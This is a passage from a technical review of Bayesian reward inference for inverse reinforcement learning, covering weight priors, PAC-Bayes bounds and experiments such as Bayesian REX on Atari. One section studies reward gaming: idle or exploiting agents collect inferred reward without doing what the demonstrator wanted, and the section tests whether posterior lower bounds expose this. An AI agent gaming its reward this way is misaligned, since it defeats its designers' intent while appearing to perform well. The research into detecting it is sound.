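For the five choices, we treat the gap as a single weight with prior N(0, 2). We start from μ = 0 and σ = 1, with a step size of 0.1 and the closed-form KL. If the draw is ε = 1, the sampled gap is 1 and the model gives each demonstrated choice a probability of 73%. The gradient for μ is −5 × 0.27 ≈ −1.34, so the mean rises to 0.13, while σ grows to 1.08. If the draw is ε = −1, the sampled gap is −1 and each choice has a probability of 27%. The gradient for μ is then −3.66, so the mean rises to 0.37 and σ falls to 0.88. Draws that fit the choices poorly produce larger updates than draws that fit well, so on average the distribution's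 mean rises and the distribution narrows.

The algorithm doubles the number of parameters. It doesn't have to increase the amount of planning per step, since *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also solves the decision problem at every gradient step to train a single network. But averaging several draws to reduce noise requires planning once for each draw. One shortcut is to infer a point estimate of the rewards and then fit a Bayesian neural network to those values, as in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019). The estimated rewards then serve as training data, so the network's uncertainty may not reflect how weakly the demonstrations supported them.

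### What weight decay already achieves

A Gaussian prior pulls the inferred rewards towards zero, but this shrinkage doesn't require a posterior. The log of an N(0, τ²) prior is −w²/(2τ²) plus a constant, and adding this to the log-likelihood is exactly weight decay. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes its training as a search for the most probable weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most regularisation methods for ordinary networks correspond to some prior. In the example with three floor types, weight decay of the right strength gives gaps of 1.63 and 0.82, the same as the Laplace approximation. Weight decay is therefore enough to stop the gap from going to infinity.

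The full posterior also allows averaging predictions over weight settings. At the peak of the posterior, the model predicts tiles over carpet with 84% probability, and averaging over the exact posterior lowers this to 82%. For tiles over wood, where the gap is less certain, averaging over the normal approximation lowers the probability from 69% to 65%. The changes are small because none of the gaps is large. Averaging has more effect when a point estimate is confident and the posterior is wide.

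A model's log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed action. Because this function is convex, the averaged prediction never has a higher log-loss than the mean log-loss of the individual networks. However, the average may still do worse than the best individual network, or than the one that weight decay finds.

Weight decay cannot provide wider uncertainty away from the data. A network trained with it returns 0.82 for tiles over wood, with no indication that this number is less reliable than the 1.63 for tiles over carpet. Blundell and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary and Bayesian networks on a noisy curve. Where there were no training points, the ordinary network settled on one extrapolation and reduced its predicted variance to zero, whereas the Bayesian network's intervals widened. This is one curve with one input, and Blundell and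 colleagues note that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty.

Blundell and colleagues' test on handwritten digits gives less reason for optimism about overfitting. With 50,000 training images and 1,200 units in each of two layers, ordinary training had a test error of 1.88%. Bayes by Backprop with a Gaussian prior did slightly worse, at 2.04%. It reached 1.32% only with a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian, which was about as good as dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training) at 1.36%. The distribution over weights therefore helped only with a suitable prior, whose parameters they chose using 10,000 further images. Someone with five demonstrations has no comparable way to choose them. Adjusting the prior during training gave worse results, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights.

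Some networks predict better when the posterior is more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, which is evidence against treating the exact posterior as ideal. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) finds that this "cold posterior" effect persists regardless of the scale of the Gaussian prior. Sharpening the posterior in this way improves predictions but reduces the stated uncertainty, so it is a doubtful choice when that uncertainty is the reason for using the method.

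### A prior on weights is an indirect prior on rewards

People rarely have prior beliefs about individual network weights. They may know something about rewards, for example that most states have negligible reward, but a prior over weights expresses this only through the function that the network computes. As *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) points out, a vague prior over the parameters need not be vague over functions.

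A seemingly neutral prior on the weights can amount to a strong belief that the expert almost never errs. For example, a reward network might have one hidden layer of 100 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative inputs with zero. If each unit receives independent N(0, 1) inputs in two different states, and every output weight has an N(0, 1) prior, the reward gap between the two states has a standard deviation of about 8.3. With β = 1, this prior implies a 58% chance that the expert would choose one of the two states at least 99% of the time, compared with about 0.1% under the N(0, 2) prior on the gap in the five-choice example.

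The problem gets worse as the layer gets wider, because the variance of the output grows with the number of units. The standard remedy, which comes from Radford Neal and is summarised in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), is to divide the prior variance of the weights by the width of the previous hidden layer. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation of the gap to about 0.83 at any width. As the width goes to infinity, the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process.

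The effect of the prior's scale depends on the network. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) proves that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the prior's scale changes only the scale of the output. In the Boltzmann expert model, doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the predicted actions as doubling β. Choosing the prior variance for such a network therefore amounts to choosing how rational the expert is, and a few demonstrations cannot separate the two. In networks with sigmoid units, the prior's scale changes how quickly the function varies with its input, which determines how similar two states must be before a demonstration in one affects the inferred reward in the other.

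The architecture matters for the same reason. A network that receives the floor type as input links the two decisions about tiles, while one that receives only the room's coordinates might link rooms that are close together. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) finds that architecture has a major effect on predictive performance and the details of the weight prior only a minor one. This seems to conflict with the digit results of Blundell and colleagues, where changing the prior cut the error by a third. One possible reason is that the 2021 paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes more compute but is more accurate, whereas a mean-field approximation may interact badly with some priors. Neither study inferred rewards, so it is uncertain how far either finding applies to inverse reinforcement learning.

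### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

The arguments so far depend on the prior being reasonable. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the error on new data even if the prior is wrong. Let R(w) be the probability that the action ranked highest by network w differs from the expert's action in a new, randomly drawn case. Let $\hat{R}(w)$ be the share of such errors among n recorded choices. A bound by Andreas Maurer, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, presents, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution q at once,

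$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[\hat{R}(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality requires that the prior p not depend on the recorded choices, and that those choices be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. It holds for every q at once, so it still applies after training has chosen a q to fit the data, a guarantee that the corollary of Zhang and colleagues lacked.

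For the five choices, the normal distribution with mean 1.63 and standard deviation 0.92 has a KL divergence of 0.81, and about 4% of its draws wrongly rank B above A. With δ = 0.05, the bound limits the error rate to 77%, which is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With 500 choices and the same KL divergence and training error, the limit would be about 12.5%.

The bound can be useless for large networks, even with plenty of data. Alquier considers a network with 100 hidden units and weights restricted to −1 and +1, trained on 10,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels. With a uniform prior, his formula gives a bound of about 5.9 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1 (the tutorial prints 13.58, apparently a mistake). *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) obtained informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training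 examples by choosing q to minimise the bound.

The variational objective makes a closely related trade-off. In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) start from a different PAC-Bayes bound, which is smallest when n times the expected training loss plus the KL divergence from the prior is smallest. With the log-loss, n times the training loss is −log p(D | r_w), so this sum is $-\mathcal{L}(q)$ and the Bayesian posterior minimises it. This gives a reason to use the posterior that doesn't assume the prior is true. But the simplest bounds require the loss to have an upper limit, and the log-loss has one only if the rewards are bounded. With two options, β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 2.13. Even then, a basic bound in Alquier's tutorial adds about 0.57 to the expected log-loss of the exact posterior however large n is,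 which is a lot given that guessing at random has a log-loss of only 0.69.

Another difficulty is that the states in a demonstration are not independent, since each depends on the one before. Treating each whole demonstration as one independent unit reduces n from several hundred to 5. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025) proves a bound for a single long sequence in which each label depends only on the current state, much as an expert's action does. The bound divides the KL term by the pseudo-spectral gap, a number that is 1 for independent states and approaches 0 as the influence of the starting state lasts longer. For 100 recorded steps, a gap of 0.5 and the KL divergence of 0.81, this term alone adds at least 0.76 to the limit on the error rate. The theorem also assumes a stationary chain, but many demonstrations run from a fixed start to a goal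 and stop.

All these bounds limit errors in predicting actions in states like those the expert visited, but not errors in the reward. The two networks from the cleaning example, one penalising water and the other penalising the middle square, have the same R(w) on the original floor, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either.

A guarantee about behaviour in new environments requires independent samples of environments rather than of recorded choices. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) first learns a distribution over policies from demonstrations and uses it as the prior. It then adjusts the distribution in simulated training environments and derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected cost in new environments. The method must measure each policy's cost in every training environment, so the designer must already know the objective that inverse reinforcement learning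 is supposed to infer.

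## What happened when reward networks were given uncertain weights?

Few researchers have trained a reward network with uncertain weights through a planner, as in the Bayes by Backprop steps above. Each published experiment simplifies the problem, and the simplification determines what the resulting uncertainty is about.

### A simulated order book

The most direct use of a Bayesian neural network as a reward model is in a finance workshop paper by Jacobo Roa-Vicens and colleagues. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* tries to infer what a trader wants from their orders. A limit order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a security. The paper simulates a book that contains only the best price on each side. At each step, three automatic traders place one order each, usually on the side that previously had more orders. An expert trader chooses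 how many orders to match on each side, up to three in total, knowing only the previous state of the book. A state consists of the unmatched orders on each side and the expert's inventory, which ranges from −5 to 5. An episode lasts five steps, or fewer if the inventory exceeds its limit.

The expert has one of two reward functions. The linear one is the number of orders matched, h. The exponential one also penalises a large inventory i in either direction:

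$$r = 1 - e^{-a(h - b|i|)},$$

where a and b set the trader's aversion to risk. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, matching three orders with no inventory earns 0.95, while matching none with an inventory of 5 costs 11.2.

The method first maximises a maximum-causal-entropy likelihood, which gives a point estimate of the reward in each demonstrated state. It then fits a mean-field Bayesian neural network that maps the features of a state to its estimated reward. The experiments compared this network with a linear maximum-entropy model and a Gaussian process, using between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations. All three methods learned the linear reward fairly well in terms of expected value difference. On the exponential reward, the network and the Gaussian process did much better than the linear model, and the network came to outperform the Gaussian process as the number of demonstrations grew.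 It also needed less computing time.

The linear model's failure is unsurprising because a reward that is linear in the inventory cannot penalise both large positive and large negative positions. The experiments did not include an ordinary neural network, so it is unclear whether uncertain weights helped or whether any flexible function would have done as well.

The samples were also large relative to the problem. The book has at most 11 × 4 × 4 = 176 states, and the 512 demonstrations in the smallest experiment contain up to 2,560 steps, enough to visit each state about 14 times on average. The largest experiment could visit each state about 465 times. Five demonstrations would contain at most 25 steps and leave most states unvisited, so a lead that grows with the data is weak evidence about performance with so few demonstrations.

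The network treats the point estimates as data, so its posterior leaves out other rewards that would explain the demonstrations equally well. The training set also contains one copy of each estimate for every visit to its state, and a Bayesian regression counts each copy as independent evidence. Suppose one state's reward has an N(0, 1) prior and each estimate has a noise variance of 1. A single estimate leaves a posterior standard deviation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Fourteen copies of the same estimate reduce it to 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, although the extra copies add no information.

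Frequent visits provide some information, since each one adds an observed choice. But a choice mainly reveals preferences about the states that can follow, and roughly one visit in five is to a starting state that the simulator picked at random. The study reports only expected value difference, which doesn't test the network's intervals.

The same first author soon switched to a method without a Bayesian reward network. In *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces*, Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a market simulator on 60 days of order-book data for Tencent shares and applied AIRL, the adversarial method from the BC-IRL experiments. Policies learned from 100 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each earned 48% to 85% of what three artificial experts earned.

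### Bayesian REX: a posterior over the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, greatly reduced the computation needed for the posterior. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from ranked demonstrations and treats only the last layer of the reward network as uncertain.

Let $R_w(\tau)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards along a trajectory τ. If someone ranks $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$, the method assigns this judgement the probability

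$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R_w(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R_w(\tau_j)}}.$$

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all ranked pairs. It can be computed from the two reward totals for each pair, without solving a decision problem.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot in the six-square example ranks the dry detour above the direct route through B. If B carries a penalty, the detour totals 1 and the direct route 0, so with β = 2 the owner would rank them this way with probability 88%. If B is an ordinary square, both routes total 1 and the probability is 50%. Starting from equal odds, the ranking raises the probability that the owner minds the wet floor to 64%, compared with 77% after the demonstrated detour. The ranking compares two complete routes, while the demonstration records four choices, each against every alternative available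 at the time.

Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer saves more time. The earlier layers turn each state into 64 features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $w$ is the last layer's weights. A trajectory's total reward is $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of its features. The algorithm computes $\Phi_\tau$ once for each demonstration and reuses it. With 12 demonstrations, testing a new $w$ takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, plus evaluating the ranking formula.

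To draw from the posterior, the algorithm starts with a random w of length 1. At each step, it adds a little Gaussian noise to w and rescales the result to length 1. If the new w has a higher posterior probability than the old one, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, the probability of acceptance is the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that, which left 9,750 draws. Running 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop. A single draw with standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor.

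The weights in the earlier layers are still point estimates. Pretraining uses the same 12 demonstrations to teach the network to rank them, reconstruct frames, and predict the action between two frames, the time between them and the next frame's features. The algorithm then freezes these layers. If they fail to encode something that matters for the reward, no sample of w can recover it, and the posterior will not reflect the omission.

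The rankings may also make the posterior too narrow. Twelve ranked demonstrations form 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if each pair were independent evidence, even though the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55.

With very few demonstrations, standard Bayesian IRL can do much better than Bayesian REX. On 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features, Bayesian REX lost an average of 1.78 in reward with two ranked random trajectories, 0.42 with five and 0.02 with ten. Standard Bayesian IRL lost 0.04 with two optimal demonstrations. In another comparison, both methods received optimal demonstrations, and Bayesian REX ranked them above random behaviour that it generated itself. With two demonstrations, the losses were almost equal, at 0.051 for Bayesian REX and 0.045 for standard Bayesian IRL. With 30, they were 0.034 and 0.006. Bayesian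 REX offers the least benefit on small grids like these, where planning is easy.

### Scores on five Atari games

The main tests used five Atari games, each with 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents. The experimenters ranked the demonstrations by true game score but did not give the network the scores. They then trained new agents on the inferred reward for 50 million frames. The table shows the average true scores for agents trained on the mean of the posterior and on its most probable reward. T-REX is an earlier method that learns a point estimate from the same rankings. The last two columns show ways to represent uncertainty that take less computation.

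| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 1,165 | 388 |

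(The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two Bayesian REX columns. A separate evaluation of the Enduro agents, with scores of 497 for the mean and 134 for the most probable reward, supports the order used here.)

The posterior mean beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. Bayesian REX also had additional pretraining tasks, so the comparison with T-REX does not isolate the effect of uncertain weights. The methods in the first two learned columns make a better comparison because they use the same features and differ only in whether they average over the posterior or take its peak. Averaging was far better on Enduro, moderately better on Seaquest and Space Invaders, and slightly worse on the other two. Each score is an average over 30 games, which does not measure how much the result would change if the agent were trained again.

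Pretraining made a larger difference. When the network was pretrained on the self-supervised tasks without the ranking task, Beam Rider scores fell below 200 and Enduro scores fell to zero. With the ranking task alone, Space Invaders scores rose to about 1,400 or more. The method treats the pretrained features as certain, but they affected the results at least as much as the distribution over the last layer.

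### Can the posterior detect reward gaming?

The draws of w also give an estimate of how well any policy would do. Let $\Phi_\pi$ be policy π's total features per game, averaged here over 100 games. Each draw gives a predicted return of $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$, and together these form a distribution. Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile of this distribution as a lower bound, which the true return should exceed with 95% probability if the posterior is right.

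They tested the bound on four partly trained agents, A to D, in roughly increasing order of true score, and on an agent that does nothing. In some games this idle agent survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. If the inferred reward gives a little for every step survived, it can earn a large total without scoring a point. This is reward gaming, in which an agent collects the inferred reward without doing what the demonstrator wanted.

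| Game | Idle: mean | Idle: 5th percentile | A: 5th percentile | D: mean | D: 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 48.2 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

The lower bound corrected the mean's ranking of the idle agent only on Beam Rider. There, the idle agent's mean is almost twice agent D's, but its lower bound is far below that of every agent that plays. On Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean and the lower bound both rank the idle agent last, so the posterior's spread was not needed. On Breakout, the bound still ranks the idle agent above agent A, and on Seaquest, idling looks more than 30 times as good as playing well.

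Dividing the rewards by game length shows why the first and fourth rows differ. On Beam Rider, the mean reward per idle step is 0.001 and the 5th percentile is −0.016, so even the sign is uncertain. Over 100,000 steps, this small uncertainty adds up to a large one. On Seaquest, the mean is about 0.025 per step for both the idle agent and agent D. The inferred reward mostly counts steps, and it does so in nearly all the draws, presumably because better demonstrations also lasted longer.

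More rankings can correct such errors once someone has noticed them. Adding a single ranked segment of idle play on Seaquest lowered the idle agent's bound from 842.5 to −578. On Breakout, the lower bound was also misleadingly low for a good agent. An agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, compared with 41 for agent D, but its lower bound was −370. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the posterior was based on little evidence about play beyond that score. After the experimenters ranked one of this agent's games above the demonstrations and one idle game below them, the agent's bound rose to 289 and the idle agent's fell to −13.5.

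Another test on Beam Rider examined agents trained to maximize the inferred reward. In games cut off at 2,000 steps, an agent trained on the true reward scored 2,135, while one trained on the most probable inferred reward scored 649. Yet the lower bound computed from the posterior was higher for the second agent (38.1 against 19.5). An agent trained on a reward tends to find situations where that reward is too high, and here the draws of w shared the error. The bound was lowest for a third agent, which dodged back and forth and scored almost nothing.

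In one of the five games tested, the lower bound clearly exposed an idle agent that the mean had ranked first. The tests support a more limited claim than the one in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025), which describes this work as the first practical approach to detecting reward gaming automatically.

### An uncertain classifier for imitation

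Adversarial imitation learning uses no rankings. Its standard form, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between training a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and training the agent to make the two harder to distinguish. Let $D_\phi(s,a)$ be the discriminator's probability that a state and action came from the agent. GAIL trains the agent to minimise $\log D_\phi(s,a)$, which is lower when the agent's behaviour looks more like the expert's.

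Jeon, Seo and Kim (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach to Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the single discriminator with several draws from a posterior over its weights φ. The agent minimises the average cost,

$$c(s,a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log D_{\phi_k}(s,a).$$

Suppose one of five discriminators estimates a probability of 0.1 that an action came from the agent, while the other four estimate 0.9. The first discriminator alone would assign a cost of −2.3, a strong incentive to repeat the action. The average cost across all five is only −0.54, so the agent gains less from a single network's error.

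The draws come from Stein variational gradient descent, which moves K sets of weights, called particles, at the same time. The update for a particle φ is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Big( k(\phi_j, \phi)\, \nabla_{\phi_j} \log p(\phi_j) + \nabla_{\phi_j} k(\phi_j, \phi) \Big),$$

where p is the posterior, α is a step size and the kernel k measures how similar two particles are. The first term moves the particles towards probable weights, and the second pushes them apart so that they do not all end up at the same peak. With a single particle, the method simply searches for the most probable weights. Jeon and colleagues used five particles, which can give only a rough picture of a posterior over more than 10,000 weights.

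The method was tested on five simulated locomotion tasks, with 25 expert trajectories for four of them and 240 for the humanoid. Its final scores were close to those of a well-tuned GAIL. On the four-legged "Ant", for example, the Bayesian method scored 4,809 and GAIL scored 4,759, while on "HalfCheetah" they scored 4,971 and 5,023. The methods were also compared with only 1,000 new state-action pairs per training round (5,000 for the two largest tasks), instead of 50,000. They learned equally fast on the simplest task, but the Bayesian method needed fewer rounds than GAIL as the tasks became larger.

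The agent therefore needed less practice of its own. The number of expert demonstrations stayed the same, so the experiments do not show that uncertain weights reduce the need for them. The prior was also uninformative, so it did not regularise the network towards simple rewards, and the gain probably came from averaging.

A discriminator is also a poor substitute for the expert's reward. It separates the expert from the current agent, so its target changes whenever the agent improves. Once the two behave identically, the best discriminator outputs 50% for every input and no longer ranks any behavior above another. A posterior over its weights represents uncertainty about this temporary classification, and the method uses only the posterior's average, not its spread.

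### Dropout, ensembles and weight averaging

Several methods need less computation because they produce many reward networks without computing a posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction as well as training, and uses the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble trains several networks from different initial weights, often on different samples of the data. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) records the weights at many points late in training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws new networks from it. It needs only one training run, but it samples only the region around a single solution.

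Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks and with last-layer dropout, which switched off each feature with probability 0.5. With dropout, the idle agent's lower bound was below those of agents A to D only on Beam Rider and Space Invaders. On Breakout, the idle agent's bound was 3,912, compared with 28.5 for agent D.

One reason is that the spread from dropout need not shrink with more data. Suppose 64 features each contribute 1/64 to a predicted return of 1. If dropout removes each feature with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest to preserve the mean, the standard deviation of the return is 1/8. It is the same after five demonstrations or five thousand, as long as training arrives at the same weights. If the network mistakenly predicts a large return, the spread grows only in proportion, so the lower bound stays well above zero.

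The ensemble ranked the idle agent below agents A to D in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But on Breakout and Seaquest it ranked agent A, the worst of those four, as the best. The new agent trained on the ensemble's Seaquest reward scored zero. The ensemble seems to penalise long games of Seaquest in general, so it may have ranked the idle agent last there only because its games were long.

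The bounds are not strictly comparable either. Bayesian REX first averages the features over 100 games, so its percentile reflects only uncertainty about the reward. The ensemble's percentile also includes random variation between games, and with only five networks, the one that predicts the lowest returns can determine the result.

Ensembles also did better than dropout in a related comparison, although the networks there predicted Q-values while an agent learned from a known reward. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025), an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.83 after 2.6 hours, and dropout scored 0.60 after 20.3 hours. Dropout was slower because each uncertainty estimate required 1,000 passes through the networks.

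There is less evidence about SWAG on reward networks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods For Deep Neural Network's In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis project, set out to evaluate SWAG, dropout and ensembles on small grid problems. Its GitHub listing, last updated in 2023, includes the methods and test environments but no results.

### Work since 2025

Some reward models for language models, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, also combine fixed features with an uncertain final stage. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles in which several small networks, called heads, take the same features from a pretrained language model as input. A penalty keeps each head's weights close to their random initial values so that the heads remain different.

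The heads of such an ensemble can assign different rewards but predict the same preferences, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. For example, one head may give two answers rewards of 1 and 0, while another gives them 6 and 5. Both heads predict the same preference with the same confidence, but the standard deviation across them is about 3.5 for each answer. *RewardUQ* warns that these constants can ruin the calibration of the uncertainty estimates unless training controls them. Measuring the spread of the difference between the two rewards avoids the problem, and in this example that spread is zero.

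Other recent work places the uncertainty outside the weights. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method uses uncertain Q-values. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution for each reward but leaves correlations between the rewards of different states and actions to future work.

*Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Lin and Shin, 2025) is the most direct successor to the ranking approach. Its network has fixed weights and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every reward. It learned from 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments and ranked trajectories slightly more accurately than T-REX on three locomotion tasks, for example 98.4% against 97.4% on Ant. Agents trained on its mean reward also earned more reward than agents trained with T-REX.

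However, the training objective cannot determine the variance. It scores each trajectory by the exponential of

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Big(\mu(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(s,a)\Big),$$

so only the sum of the two terms matters. A mean of 1 with a variance of 0 fits the rankings exactly as well as a mean of 0 with a variance of 2. Lin and Shin found higher variances where good and bad demonstrators behaved alike, but the likelihood would have been the same without them. This ambiguity affects the mean as well, which is the only part of the output that the agents use.

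## Can a network represent uncertain rewards without uncertain weights?

A network can represent uncertain rewards even if each weight has a single value. For each state, it outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward. Training adjusts the weights until these distributions approximate the reward posterior.

This makes the prior easier to choose, because the designer can state it directly on rewards. But the design loses two advantages of a weight posterior. The rewards of different states no longer vary together unless the designer adds correlations, and the uncertainty may not grow where there are no data. A network that outputs a standard deviation learns it only at the states where training evaluates it. At other states, the network extrapolates, and the standard deviation may be far too small.

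A standard deviation can also mean that the reward itself is random. Suppose a square's reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot enters the square ten times. If the reward is a fixed number that the observer doesn't know, the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 10. If the square gives a new random reward each time, the standard deviation is only about 3.2. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws a new reward at every step, as in the second case, although its derivation also presents the same distribution as an approximate posterior. To learn about randomness, it needs a different expert model that compares whole distributions of returns. The Boltzmann expert responds only to expected rewards, so its demonstrations contain no information about how much a reward varies around its mean. The methods below all treat the expected reward as fixed but unknown.

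### Sampling rewards by planning

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, stores a reward for each state and an optimal policy for those rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring point on a grid of possible rewards, for example by raising one state's reward by 0.1, and computes the current policy's Q-values under the new rewards. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's choice, the sampler runs policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. This usually takes only a few rounds because it starts from the old policy. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal by the same rule as Bayesian REX, using the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.

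Suppose only the reward for entering B is unknown on the six squares, its prior is uniform, and the current sample is −0.2. The detour is then worth 0.729 from A and the direct route 0.7. The sampler proposes −0.1, which raises the direct route to 0.8 and so changes the policy at A. With β = 2, the demonstrated detour has a likelihood of 0.074 under the old reward and 0.059 under the new one. The sampler therefore accepts the proposal 80% of the time and otherwise keeps −0.2 for another step.

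PolicyWalk evaluates a policy at every step, which means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. It also needs many steps, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the required number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states N if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Shrinking the rewards makes the Boltzmann expert's choices more random, though Ramachandran and Amir consider the condition harmless because rescaling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Raising β in proportion to N would restore the expert's behaviour, but their bound on the number of steps would then grow exponentially with N.

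### Recovering rewards from Q-values

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards does not. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

On the six squares, going right from A has a Q-value of −0.1, and the best Q-value at B is 1. The reward for that move is therefore −0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1, the penalty for the wet floor. Going up from A has a Q-value of 0.729, and the best Q-value at D is 0.81, so the reward is 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.

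ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, uses this to sample Q-values instead of rewards. Each proposed set of Q-values gives the likelihood immediately. The rearranged equation turns the same Q-values into rewards, and the prior is evaluated on these. If each state-action pair has its own reward, the posterior density is

$$p(Q \mid D) \propto p(D \mid Q)\; p_r\big((I - \gamma \bar{P})Q\big)\; \det(I - \gamma \bar{P}),$$

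where $p_r$ is the prior on rewards, I is the identity matrix, and $\bar{P}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows the best actions under Q.

The determinant corrects for how the transformation stretches or shrinks volume between the two spaces. It equals 1 if the best actions lead to the charger from every square. It equals 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if the best actions send the robot back and forth between two squares forever, and every other square leads to the charger or into that loop. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made little difference to their samples.

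ValueWalk does not plan inside each step, so the gradient of the posterior is easy to compute once a softmax-weighted average replaces the maximum. It can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the current sample a random momentum, follows the gradient for many small moves, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. Successive samples can then be far apart and still probable. On a 12 × 12 grid, each effectively independent sample took 246 seconds with PolicyWalk, 18 seconds with a version of PolicyWalk that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and 0.77 seconds with ValueWalk, which also switches to Q-values.

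Sampling Q-values is less convenient when rewards have structure. The six squares allow 12 moves, so there are 12 Q-values, but a reward that depends only on the square entered has six free numbers. Most combinations of 12 Q-values match no such reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead. PolicyWalk may work better for more complicated structures because it can search the few reward parameters directly. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk in its structured environment and ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward.

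In continuous spaces, ValueWalk samples the weights of a Q-network, not a reward network. For each proposed set of weights, it computes Q-values, recovers the rewards at a chosen set of states and actions, and evaluates a Gaussian-process prior on those rewards. The weights have no separate prior. The published algorithm omits the volume correction in this setting, so the distribution it samples depends partly on how the network is built. The networks were small, ranging from one hidden layer of 8 units to two layers of 24 units each, and sampling took 2 to 19 hours.

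### AVRIL: uncertain rewards and one Q-function

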